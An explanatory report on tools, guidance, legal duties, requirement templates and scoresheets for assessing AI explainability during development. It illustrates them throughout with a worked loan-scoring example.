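# Tools and checklists for assessing the explainability of AI systems during development

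## What it means to assess explainability during development

Explainability is how well someone can give a particular person the reasons for an AI system's outputs, in a form that person can use. Banks, hospitals and public agencies rely on systems whose outputs affect people's lives, and many of those systems contain models that even their builders cannot follow step by step. Regulators and customers therefore ask developers for evidence that the developers can explain what their systems do. Assessing explainability during development means gathering that evidence while the team is still choosing the model, preparing the data and testing the results. Developers can use guidance documents, questionnaires and software for this.

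### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

Explainability is often discussed alongside transparency and interpretability. Transparency is the broader of these two terms and concerns how much people can find out about a system, including its purpose, its data, its limits and who runs it. Interpretability usually describes the model itself. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a small decision tree or a short linear formula. A bank can be quite transparent about a credit model, publishing what data it uses and how often it errs, and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected them.

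Policy documents use these terms in other senses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the three as distinct properties in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework it is now revising. There, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a checklist for companies that want to demonstrate responsible practice, makes explainability a component of transparency. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a reading of the EU's AI Act, places both explainability and interpretability under transparency. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes definitions that also differ in their intended audience. Transparency has to reach people without a technical background, whereas explainability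 requires only that experts in the field understand the reasons. By that definition, a credit model counts as explainable even if only a credit analyst can follow its reasons.

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, and found that policies often rest on coarse notions of what an explanation is. By then, the EU's own expert group had added another term, "explicability". Researchers are not much more precise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that papers on recommendation systems do not clearly separate explainability from interpretability. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) reports that there is still no universally applicable definition.

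The confusion causes practical problems. A developer told to make a credit model "interpretable" could reasonably choose a small decision tree, following the machine-learning sense, or attach a plain-language note to each decision, following NIST's. Either choice would dissatisfy a client who had the other sense in mind. The documents usually offer no measurement that would settle the matter, because most of them do not specify how developers should evaluate explainability or report the results, according to *Transparent AI* (2025).

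### A refused loan

An invented bank makes the remaining terms concrete. It scores loan applicants with a formula, counting income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 50 + yearly income − 2 × existing debt − 10 × late payments in the past two years

The bank lends to applicants who score 60 points or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000, debts of €10,000 and two late payments scores 50 + 40 − 20 − 20 = 50, so the bank refuses the loan.

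This model is interpretable. The formula is a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour, and the applicant's own sum is a local explanation, which accounts for one decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), makes the same point about logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The model's coefficients describe every case, and anyone can explain one person's result by plugging in that person's figures.

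Local explanations include counterfactuals and feature attributions. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. One late payment fewer would have brought the applicant to 60 points, and so would €5,000 less debt. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, measured against a baseline, which is the reference input or data used for comparison. If the baseline is an average applicant with an income of €45,000, debts of €8,000 and half a late payment, who scores 74, the refused applicant falls 24 points short, with 15 due to late payments, 5 to income and 4 to debt. If the baseline is a typical successful applicant with an income of €65,000, the same €8,000 of debt and no late payments, who scores 99, the gap is 49 points, with 25 due to income and only 20 to late payments. Changing the baseline therefore changes the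 "main reason" for the same refusal by the same model from late payments to income.

If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that takes two hundred inputs, nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from the model. The bank then needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method, called an explainer, computes after training. LIME and SHAP are two widely used explainers. Many explainers need no access to the model's internals and work by feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Some produce local explanations, which cover individual decisions. Others produce global explanations, which cover the model as a whole, for instance by building a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Both kinds can misdescribe the model because they are produced separately from it, a risk the old formula didn't carry because the sum that explained an applicant's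 result was also the calculation that produced it.

### Four readers of the same refusal

Lending is a common example in this field because many people have a stake in each decision. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IBM's toolkit of explanation software, uses lending to argue that a single explanation cannot serve them all.

The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and some idea of what to do about it. A counterfactual meets this need if it names something the applicant can change. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, contrasts telling people that the bank would have approved them if they were fifty or younger with telling them to cancel their credit cards. Applicants can't act on the statement about age, but it may still be useful because it reveals that the model uses age, which they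 can raise with a court or an ombudsman.

The loan officer, by contrast, must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer earlier applicants with similar files, which allows a comparison in terms that loan officers already use. The developer needs to find out whether the refusal points to a fault in the model, such as treating a blank field as a late payment or making uncertain predictions for everyone with a similar income. This takes technical detail and usually many other cases. The auditor has to judge whether the model's behaviour across all applicants complies with the law and the bank's own policy. A single refusal is little help with this, so the auditor needs a global explanation, plus enough records to check individual decisions against it.

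In practice, these roles overlap. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, point to interviews in which people moved between viewpoints, including those of roles other than their own. For example, a loan officer on the phone with a refused applicant also needs the applicant's explanation. Even so, the question "is this model explainable?" is of little use to an assessor unless it specifies to whom and for what purpose. Leue and colleagues include both in their definition of an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand a particular matter, in a given context and with a given goal.

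### Four questions about an explanation

Say the bank, now using its neural network, writes to the applicant that income was too low. An assessor can ask four things about that letter:

- Does an explanation exist?
- Is it true to the model?
- Does its reader understand it?
- Is the decision right?

People often run these together, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

The existence of an explanation is the easiest thing to establish. The first principle that Phillips and colleagues propose requires only that a system supply some evidence or reason for its output, and they say explicitly that it sets no standard for the explanation's quality.

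Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. If a bank's letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, but late payments drove the score down and income hardly mattered, the explanation is clear but false. Winikoff and colleagues argue that an invented explanation can be worse than none because it misleads. The applicant might spend two years working towards a higher salary and be refused again. The researchers see most reason to trust explanations that come directly from the component that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. If an explanation comes from a separate proxy model, they recommend changing the supposed reason in a hypothetical case and checking whether the behaviour changes. The bank could raise the income in the applicant's file, run the model again and see if the score moves. Stability, meaning how little an explanation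 changes when the input, the random seed or the run changes slightly, matters for a similar reason. If the software names income in one run and late payments in the next, for the same file and against the same baseline, the bank has no good grounds for putting either in a letter.

Understanding depends on the reader. A printout of two hundred attributions might be perfectly faithful to the model but useless to the applicant. Phillips and colleagues accept that faithfulness and ease of understanding conflict, because a short, simple account leaves out some of what the model does and most audiences cannot follow a complete one. Software alone cannot show whether an explanation is understandable, so somebody has to test it with the people it is for. Researchers do this less than they could. In the literature that CSET reviewed, they checked whether a system met its designers' specifications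 far more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world.

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. A bank may refuse a loan because of two late payments and explain this accurately and clearly, but the refusal is still wrong if the payments belong to another customer of the same name. A bank can also give a made-up reason for a sound refusal. Researchers have long had standard measures of whether a model's decisions are accurate, but measures of whether its explanations are accurate were still in development in 2021, when Phillips and colleagues wrote. Górski argues that an account of a model's internal logic never amounts to a justification, which has to appeal to legal, procedural and social norms. He would have the law read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include a justification. Borrowers may well deserve that, but there is still a strong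 case for recording explanation and justification separately in an assessment, because people often discover from a faithful explanation that a decision had no justification.

### The tools

Developers can use existing tools for some of this work. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed what they call AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, focusing mainly on those that governments and international organisations publish. Their definition covers anything that helps people map, measure or manage an AI system and its risks to put principles of trustworthy AI into practice. They distinguish six types, which fall into three groups when applied to explainability.

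| Type in Kaye and Dixon | What it includes | Kind of aid |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | General education, advice, factors to consider | Guidance document |
| Procedural framework | Process steps or a suggested workflow | Guidance document |
| Technical framework | Technical methods or detailed technical steps | Guidance document |
| Self-assessment questions | Single questions or a detailed questionnaire | Questionnaire |
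| Technical code or software | Technical methods with specific code or software | Software |
| Scoring or classification output | Criteria for a class, or a mechanism that yields a score or rating | Questionnaire or software |

The last row falls under two kinds because a score can come from adding up answers on a form or from a computation on the model. A questionnaire consists largely of process checks, which are questions the developer answers with documents showing that the team took a certain step. Software can run technical tests, which measure the model itself. Signed minutes can prove that a meeting about the credit model's explanations took place, but somebody has to run the model to show that late payments drove the score. A tool's official origin does not guarantee its quality either. More than 38% of the tools that Kaye and Dixon reviewed mention, recommend or incorporate at least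 one measure that scholars have shown to be problematic.

### What a team can still change

Explainability is hard to add at the end of development. Leue and colleagues class it as a non-functional requirement, a quality that engineers must plan for alongside the system's functions. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly asks organisations in *Policies and procedures* to cover explainability from concept to deployment.

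The biggest choice is the type of model. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* asks developers to show a preference for models that are interpretable by default or can better explain their output, and to document the rationale, risks and trade-offs if they choose otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Phillips and colleagues cite sources that assert a trade-off, but also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases an interpretable model is just as accurate. During development, a team can test this on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them. Once a bank has a neural network in service, with staff and procedures built around it, post hoc explanation is usually the only option left. In Arya and colleagues' loan example, a bank executive wants an overall view of a model already in use and gets it through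 a surrogate model.

The available data can also limit which explanation methods a team can use. One method in IBM's toolkit trains a model on past decisions and the explanations that loan officers wrote for them, so that the model returns a decision and a reason in the officers' language. The method only works if the bank has already collected those explanations.

Logging is probably easier to neglect. *AI Verify* calls for developers to store inputs and outputs for a reasonable period, record whether a human accepted or rejected the system's recommendation, and track the code, parameters and source data behind each version of the model. If the applicant contests the refusal eight months later, the bank may have retrained its model twice by then. Without the original inputs and the old version, even the best available explainer can only describe how a different model would have treated the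 application.

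## Turning guidance documents into testable requirements

A team needs to know which explanations it will have to give before it can choose a model, collect data and set up logs to support them. Guidance documents help by advising developers on whom to explain a system to, what to explain and how much effort a given risk deserves. They rarely include pass criteria, so the team still has to write requirements, meaning statements about its own system that a tester can mark as true or false.

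### Whom to explain to, what to explain and how much

The most detailed advice on what to explain comes from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Their 2020 guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, describes six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. The other five cover who is responsible and how to get a human review, what data went into the decision, what the developers did about fairness, how they made the system safe and accurate, and how they considered its impact. Developers prioritise these types according to the sector, the audience, the urgency, the data and the effect on the person. A refused loan applicant would probably need the rationale and the route to a human review straight away, while the rest could go on a web page. The guidance is not a statutory code,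 and the ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

The four principles that Phillips and colleagues proposed for NIST concern the quality of explanations more than their subject. They require a system to give explanations that its audience understands and that are faithful to the model. The last principle, "knowledge limits", requires the system to operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a bank that trained its model on salaried borrowers may do better to send a self-employed applicant's file to a loan officer, because the model's score and any reason given for it would be based on borrowers unlike the applicant.

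The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025. It relates explanation methods to the objectives of different stakeholders and to the stages of a system's life cycle. It is a technical specification, which standards bodies use for subjects that are still developing. A team can use it to find candidate methods, but following it does not show that a particular explanation works.

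How much explanation guidance documents advise usually depends on risk. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets out a testing framework for the UK public sector in which a typo-correcting assistant needs much lighter checks than a system that diagnoses illness. For explainability, the framework recommends tools such as SHAP and LIME, review by domain experts, and checks that users understand the explanations. Teams should check whether explanations are "accurate, complete, and useful", which covers both fidelity and understanding. The framework's sample scorecard sets thresholds for accuracy (90%), response time (one second) and disparities between groups (at most 3%), but has no entry for explainability. The closest the framework comes to measuring explainability is an example of pilot feedback in which users found explanations confusing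 in 3 out of 10 cases, and Boban doesn't indicate whether a team should accept that rate.

Australia's technical standard for AI in government is firmer about who should take part in the tests. Under *Statement 27*, criterion 98, agencies must test explainability and transparency "as per the requirements". They must check that the target audience can understand the outputs, using diverse test subjects who represent the target population, and that the right information is available to the right user. A developer therefore can't rely on a colleague to judge whether a letter is clear. But the tests depend on how specific the requirements are, and an agency that requires only that the model be explainable has little to test against.

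### What EU law requires, and from when

Lenders in the EU and their suppliers must also plan for legal duties. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the Act's high-risk uses. Two of the Act's articles deal with explanation, each for a different audience.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is written to inform the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must make it transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. If the bank buys its credit model, Article 13 governs what the supplier tells the bank but gives the applicant no direct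 rights. The phrase "where applicable" also seems to allow systems that cannot explain their outputs at all.

Article 86 of the same consolidated text gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, with an exception for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the answer.

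Article 13 was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. Some papers from 2026 wrongly say that Article 13 has bound such systems since August.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
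| Article 13, for high-risk AI in products under EU product legislation (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 still applies from the Act's general date, because lawmakers did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains it. But a refused applicant may not be able to use it yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the amending regulation, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act binds its operators only once they significantly change its design. The Act's prohibitions apply regardless, and systems that public authorities use have a 2030 deadline. Read literally, this could also keep many of today's credit models outside Article 86.

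A bank would be unwise to rely on either argument. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law provides no such right. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, discusses the leading case in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). An algorithm had rated a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the decision, citing trade secrets among other defences. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles behind her result. A general description of how credit scoring works would not have been enough.

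### What makes a requirement well written

Neither the guidance nor the law supplies a requirement that a developer can build to and a tester can check. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues studied how to write one in *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026). They screened 70 papers, drew on eight and interviewed three developers. Twenty practitioners then rated 21 possible qualities of a good explainability requirement, and the researchers settled on ten.

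Six of the ten qualities concern wording: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, readability, objectivity and terminological clarity. Meeting them involves avoiding words such as "fast", "appropriate" and "intuitive", defining terms and keeping sentences short. Article 13 would fail this check because it refers to an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". The other four qualities relate more to testing. A verifiable requirement includes measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages. A complete one states the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome. A singular requirement covers one thing, and a structured one follows a template.

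Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off the list because nobody can judge it from the text alone, although it was among the qualities that practitioners most often put in their top five. A requirement to tell applicants their exact score within an hour could satisfy all ten qualities and still be useless to people who wanted to know why the bank refused them.

The researchers also built a web tool around the ten qualities. The user enters a need for explanation, such as a complaint in an app review, and the language model GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement. The tool scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each quality and suggests fixes, and the user revises the draft. The tool also covers needs that call for a direct reply to the app's users, or a change to the system that makes an explanation unnecessary, instead of an explanation inside the app.

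Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Because the handwritten ones came first, practice may account for part of the gain, and the study's statistical model is compatible with a saving anywhere from zero to 57%. Eighteen software developers then compared the two sets, and their preferences showed no significant difference in how well written the requirements were or how much they would help with implementation. When judging help with implementation, they preferred the tool's version 124 times and the handwritten one 107 times, with 93 ties.

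This is weak support for the tool. At 26 seconds per requirement, a bank with a dozen explainability requirements would save about five minutes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ten qualities improve requirements, because participants had the guideline when they wrote by hand too. The tool's failures are more instructive, because they show that a requirement can be neatly worded without anyone having worked out what the user needs. One requirement called for explanations to make a mathematics app easier to understand and suggested tooltips and clear error messages, but it didn't specify which parts confused people, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check them. Another turned a complaint about wrong juice quantities in a shopping list into an "explainability" requirement, when the user needed the quantities to be right.

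### Rewriting "the loan model shall be explainable"

The bank from the previous section might start with exactly this sentence. It names no reader, no question, no time limit and no way to fail. A version for the refused applicant could read:

> When the bank refuses a loan application, the system shall send the applicant, within one working day, a letter naming the two facts that counted most against them, compared with last year's average applicant. The letter passes if at least 16 of 20 recent applicants can name both facts after reading a sample once.

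The requirement specifies an average applicant as the baseline because two competent engineers using different baselines could send the same applicant different reasons. In the earlier example, the letter would name late payments and income, with income accounting for 5 points and debt for 4. If the average debt had been €7,000 instead of €8,000, debt would have accounted for 6 points and replaced income in the letter.

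The pass mark of 16 out of 20 also affects how often the test misjudges a letter. If only 60% of all applicants would understand the letter, the binomial formula gives about a 5% chance that at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen readers would still name both facts, so a poor letter rarely passes. A letter that 90% of applicants understand passes about 96% of the time. One that 80% understand passes only about 63% of the time, even though 16 out of 20 is 80%. A bank that is content with 80% should therefore test more people or accept that it will sometimes rewrite an adequate letter.

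The test covers understanding only. A letter that blames income clearly and wrongly would pass it, so the bank needs a companion requirement for fidelity:

> The tester draws 100 refused applications at random and, in each one, replaces one input at a time with the average applicant's value. In at least 95 of the 100, the two facts in the letter shall be the two inputs whose replacement raises the score most.

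Replacing the refused applicant's two late payments with the average of 0.5 raises the score from 50 to 65. Changing income to the average raises it to 55, and changing debt raises it to 54, so a letter that names late payments and income is correct. Changing one input at a time is an exact check for the old formula but only a rough one for a neural network, where inputs can act in combination. It should still catch a letter that cites an input the model hardly uses.

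Keeping the two requirements separate follows the advice on singularity, and the team can see what to fix when a test fails. If readers fail the comprehension test, the letter needs rewriting. A failure on the fidelity test is probably due to a fault in the explainer, which better prose won't fix. The bank can check the time limit from its logs, without an experiment. To prepare for Article 86, the bank would also require the letter to describe the model's part in the decision, including whether a loan officer reviewed the result.

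Other readers need their own requirements. A loan officer with an applicant on the phone might need to know within 30 seconds whether anything in the file should be checked. The bank could test this by planting errors in ten files, such as late payments that belong to another customer, and requiring officers to catch at least eight. This would be a better test than asking officers to repeat the model's reasons.

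### Whether guidance is too general to test

None of these numbers came from a guidance document, which supports the complaint in *Transparent AI* that most such documents leave evaluation open. The UK framework advises checking user comprehension, for example, but one bank could test 20 applicants, another could ask two members of staff, and both could report that they had followed the advice. The delay to the AI Act shows the risk of leaving the details for later. Lawmakers wrote general duties and relied on standards to supply technical solutions. When the standards, other guidance and national authorities were not ready on time, the European Union postponed the duties.

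The usual reply is that explanation needs depend on context. Boban presents the UK framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard" and wants departments to adapt it to their own services. Obaidi and colleagues left out correctness for much the same reason, and they warn that overly detailed requirements can become infeasible or needlessly restrictive. A comprehension rate of 80% might be too low for a letter about a cancer referral, while testing a spelling corrector that way would not be worth the effort. Some standards, including IEEE 7001 on transparency, do fix levels in advance, but no single figure could suit every system that needs to provide explanations.

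The reply is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but it does little to justify guidance that never requires developers to set their own. A document could leave every number to the developer and still require them to name the intended reader, write down the pass condition before testing and report the result even if it is bad. *Statement 27* partly does this by requiring agencies to test functional performance against "pre-defined metrics" and to have people verify the design of tests for correctness, consistency and completeness. Adding one line would extend the metrics requirement to explainability.

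Developers who set their own pass marks may set them too low, so someone outside the team should approve them. Developers may also test for the wrong thing. BEUC argues that an explanation should enable people to spot a violation of their rights and complain, and it warns that Article 86 could otherwise become a formality. The comprehension test above is too easy by that standard, because an applicant can repeat "late payments and low income" without realising that there is anything to dispute. A harder test would give 20 people a letter citing a late payment when their sample file shows they paid on time, and count how many notice the error and can work out from the letter how to challenge it.

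## Questionnaires and scoresheets

Once a bank has written requirements for its explanations, it needs a record of how far the system meets them, so that a client or an auditor doesn't have to repeat every test. Questionnaires and scoresheets provide this record, but they vary widely in detail. The EU's general checklist for trustworthy AI has two questions on explaining decisions, whereas a scoresheet from 2025 has more than thirty entries.

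### ALTAI and IEEE 7001

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is a self-assessment questionnaire from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Its two explainability questions are whether the developers explained the system's decisions to the users, and whether they continuously survey users on whether they understand those decisions. The introduction to the questions goes further and calls for explanations, as far as possible, to everyone a decision affects, directly or indirectly, so that they can contest it. But in the loan example the "users" are most naturally the loan officers, so the bank could answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to a refused applicant.

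ALTAI also notes that developers can't always say which combination of inputs led to an output, and recommends other measures for such cases, such as traceability. Its traceability questions cover whether developers can trace the data and the model or rules behind a decision, and whether they keep adequate logs. An assessor can check the answers quite easily, for example by picking a refusal from eight months ago and asking for the inputs and the model version.

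A web version of the list turns the answers into a chart of how well the system meets seven requirements for trustworthy AI. According to Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results are based on the organisation's own assessment, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system complies.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, uses a scale instead of yes-or-no answers, with levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The middle column below follows Winikoff and colleagues' summary of the end-user levels, and the last column applies it to the loan applicant.

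| Level | What an end user gets | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | A bare refusal |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant | A web page about the scoring model |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An online demonstration with invented applicants |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in specific cases | The reasons for this refusal |
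| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | The score with one late payment fewer |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An adviser program that adjusts to what the applicant already knows |

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard. An assessor assigns a level by checking whether the required property is demonstrably present. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. The researchers therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and they want assessments to give the level for each group along with the evidence. In one of their examples, a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals also explains why it stops at level 2 for users. A bank that did the same would have to write down why a refused applicant doesn't need to know the reasons, which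 would be hard to defend.

A higher level isn't always harder to reach. The draft's end-user levels do not build on each other, so a system can reach level 4 without level 3. If the bank uses a neural network, the bank can answer "what if I had one late payment fewer?" exactly by changing that input and running the model again. To answer "why did you refuse me?", it needs an explainer, whose answer may be wrong. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, which rules out false explanations, but an assessor still needs a way to detect them. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system leaves out how anyone would know that an explanation gives the actual reason.

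### The XAI question bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions that users might ask an explainable AI (XAI) system, including questions other than "why" and "what if". They started from the forms of explanation that existing software could produce and worked out which question each form answers. For instance, a feature attribution for one decision answers "why?", while a counterfactual can answer "how to be that?", meaning what would have to change for a different result.

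The bank has nine categories. Three cover the system's training data, output and performance, and a fourth, "how", covers its overall logic. The other five concern individual cases: "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". The last covers which changes would leave the result the same.

The researchers then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviewees recalled what their users wanted to know and went through the categories on cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 others that did not apply to AI products in general and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms. They also added questions to the existing categories, many about the limits of the training data, such as sample size, missing data and bias.

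Coverage of 73% is fairly good for a list that began with what algorithms could already do, but the figure comes from designers' accounts of their users, not from the users. Three years later, *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study what users need. The bank's main practical use may be in design. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes that teams first collect users' questions, then use them to choose an explanation technique and guide the evaluation.

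The interviews also show why a user's question matters less than what they will do with the answer. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the cause of a delay because they could fix a smaller problem with a phone call but could do nothing about the weather. Similarly, a refused applicant would have reason to complain about a late payment that the bank recorded by mistake, but not about a low income.

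### The 2025 scoresheet, field by field

Winikoff and colleagues drew on the question bank, IEEE 7001 and interviews with people in various roles around AI systems for their scoresheet. Before filling it in, an assessor has to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk, because without these nobody can judge whether a description of the system is adequate.

The sheet starts with four entries of **basic information**: whether the source code is available, whether the training data is available, and whether the assessor has access to the developers and to trusted experts in the field. Access to the developers matters because code is hard to understand without the people who wrote it. The researchers advise keeping separate notes on how quickly developers respond and whether they seem reluctant to discuss weaknesses.

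**Veracity** is the researchers' word for fidelity. The assessor marks the reliability of explanations as low, high or not applicable, and records what the developers did to ensure it. The assessor can ask the developers how the system generates explanations, or look for a pair of cases that shows an explanation is false. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income and debt but different payment records, and the bank approves one and refuses the other. If the refusal letter mentions only income and debt, it leaves out whatever led the bank to treat the two differently.

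Two entries cover **global explanations** of how the system works and how well it works. A supplementary checklist divides "how" into the system's structure and its process, and "how well" into performance, risks and limitations. For systems that learn from data, it adds the source and size of the data and how the developers selected and cleaned it.

The assessor begins the section on **local explanations** by ticking whether the explanations can be customised for different people, are interactive, indicate confidence, and indicate how far they generalise. To show how far its explanation generalises, a letter that gives a low salary as the reason for a decision might add that this holds only while the applicant's debts stay within a certain range.

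The **concepts** that explanations use come next: examples, features, beliefs, events or percepts (information from sensors), goals, actions, preferences and values. Several of these suit robots and software agents better than a credit model. For example, a travel assistant might recommend the bus because the user has money for a ticket and the bus is faster than walking. That explanation contains a belief about the money and a preference for the faster journey.

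The sheet then lists eleven **question types**. Four concern the past: whether something happened, why, why not, and why one thing happened rather than another, which the researchers call a contrastive question. Four matching types concern what the system will do. The last three are hypothetical and match the question bank's "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". A final field records whether the **generation of explanations** is fully automated, partially automated or manual. The sheet also has space for concepts and question types it doesn't list.

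### The loan model on the scoresheet

The bank's own assessor might fill in the sheet as follows, with the refused applicant as the reader. The assessor compares the old formula with the neural network that replaced it, assuming that applicants get a letter with reasons and an online tool for trying out other figures.

| Field | Formula | Neural network with an explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code; training data | Yes; not applicable if staff set the weights by hand | Yes; yes |
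| Developers; domain experts | Yes; yes | Yes; yes |
| Reliability of explanations | High | Low until tests show otherwise |
| Steps to ensure reliability | The letter reports the calculation itself | Replacing one input at a time in 100 refusals |
| How it works | Yes, the formula | Yes, a description of structure, inputs and training |
| How well it works | Yes, if the bank documents errors, risks and limits | Same |
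| Customised; interactive | No; yes | No; yes |
| Confidence; scope | No; yes | No; no |
| Concepts | Features | Features |
| Questions about the past | All four | All four |
| Questions about the future | None | None |
| Hypothetical questions | All three | "What if"; the other two need a search program |
| Generation | Fully automated | Fully automated |

The formula gives an exact answer to each hypothetical question about the refused applicant. They would still be refused with an income of €45,000 ("what if") but approved with one fewer late payment ("how to be that"). If the other figures stayed the same, they would be refused at any income below €50,000 ("how to still be this").

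The two columns have many of the same ticks, and the most important difference is in the reliability field. The scoresheet sensibly has no total score, which would hide that difference and count some answers more than once. When a model can only approve or refuse, "why refuse?", "why not approve?" and "why refuse rather than approve?" all have the same answer. However, the choice between "low" and "high" is too crude for a network whose letters pass the replacement test in 80 cases out of 100, so the assessor should put that figure in the field for steps taken.

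Winikoff and colleagues' examples show the same pattern. They asked ChatGPT for travel tips and then for its reasons, and it answered a wider range of questions than they expected. But they found no information on measures to make its stated reasons match the real ones. A simulation of search-and-rescue drones also answered many types of question automatically, and the researchers judged its explanations reliable because they came from logs of what the system had done.

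Four more systems had different strengths and gaps. The developers of a medical image generator had documented how it worked and how well, but it gave only a confidence figure for each image. A service robot's planning software kept a dependable log, but its developers had to assemble explanations from it by hand. A system of several learning agents described what the agents were likely to do rather than what they did in a particular run, and its question types did not clearly match those on the sheet. The developers of a taxi scheduler could explain its planning component but not its deep learning component. In such cases, the researchers prefer to annotate a single sheet and use separate sheets as a fallback.

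Only the scoresheet's creators had used it when they published it, so these results show that it can describe varied systems but not that other people would fill it in the same way. The creators also suggest using it in advance. A bank, for example, could mark the features it wants before anyone builds the loan system.

### Who answers, and at what stage

Unlike these instruments, some sector checklists specify who in an organisation should supply the answers. *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues, 2022) presents one such checklist, developed at Hogeschool Utrecht, a Dutch university of applied sciences. The researchers reviewed the literature, held 15 interviews at the business lender Floryn and the bank De Volksbank, and discussed the draft with focus groups totalling 19 people.

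Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI* has 18 checkpoints, two for the organisation as a whole and 16 for each use of AI. Every checkpoint has a responsible role, which makes the choice, and an accountable role, which approves it. These are some of the 16:

| Checkpoint | Stage | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level of explainability | Business and data understanding | Business analyst, model developer | Model owner |
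| Type of model | Model development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Who needs explanations, and what they need | Model development | Model developer | Model owner |
| What to explain to whom | Model development | Business analyst | Product owner |
| Explanation method, technique and tool | Model development | Model developer | Model owner |
| How to evaluate explanations | Model operations | Model validator | Product owner |

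Separating the two roles makes it harder for developers to approve their own low standards. The order of the stages is more questionable, because a team that followed it literally would set the required level of explainability before finding out who needs explanations, and would decide how to evaluate them only once the model was in operation. Van den Berg and colleagues partly correct for this by advising teams to discuss all the checkpoints at the start and return to them as needed.

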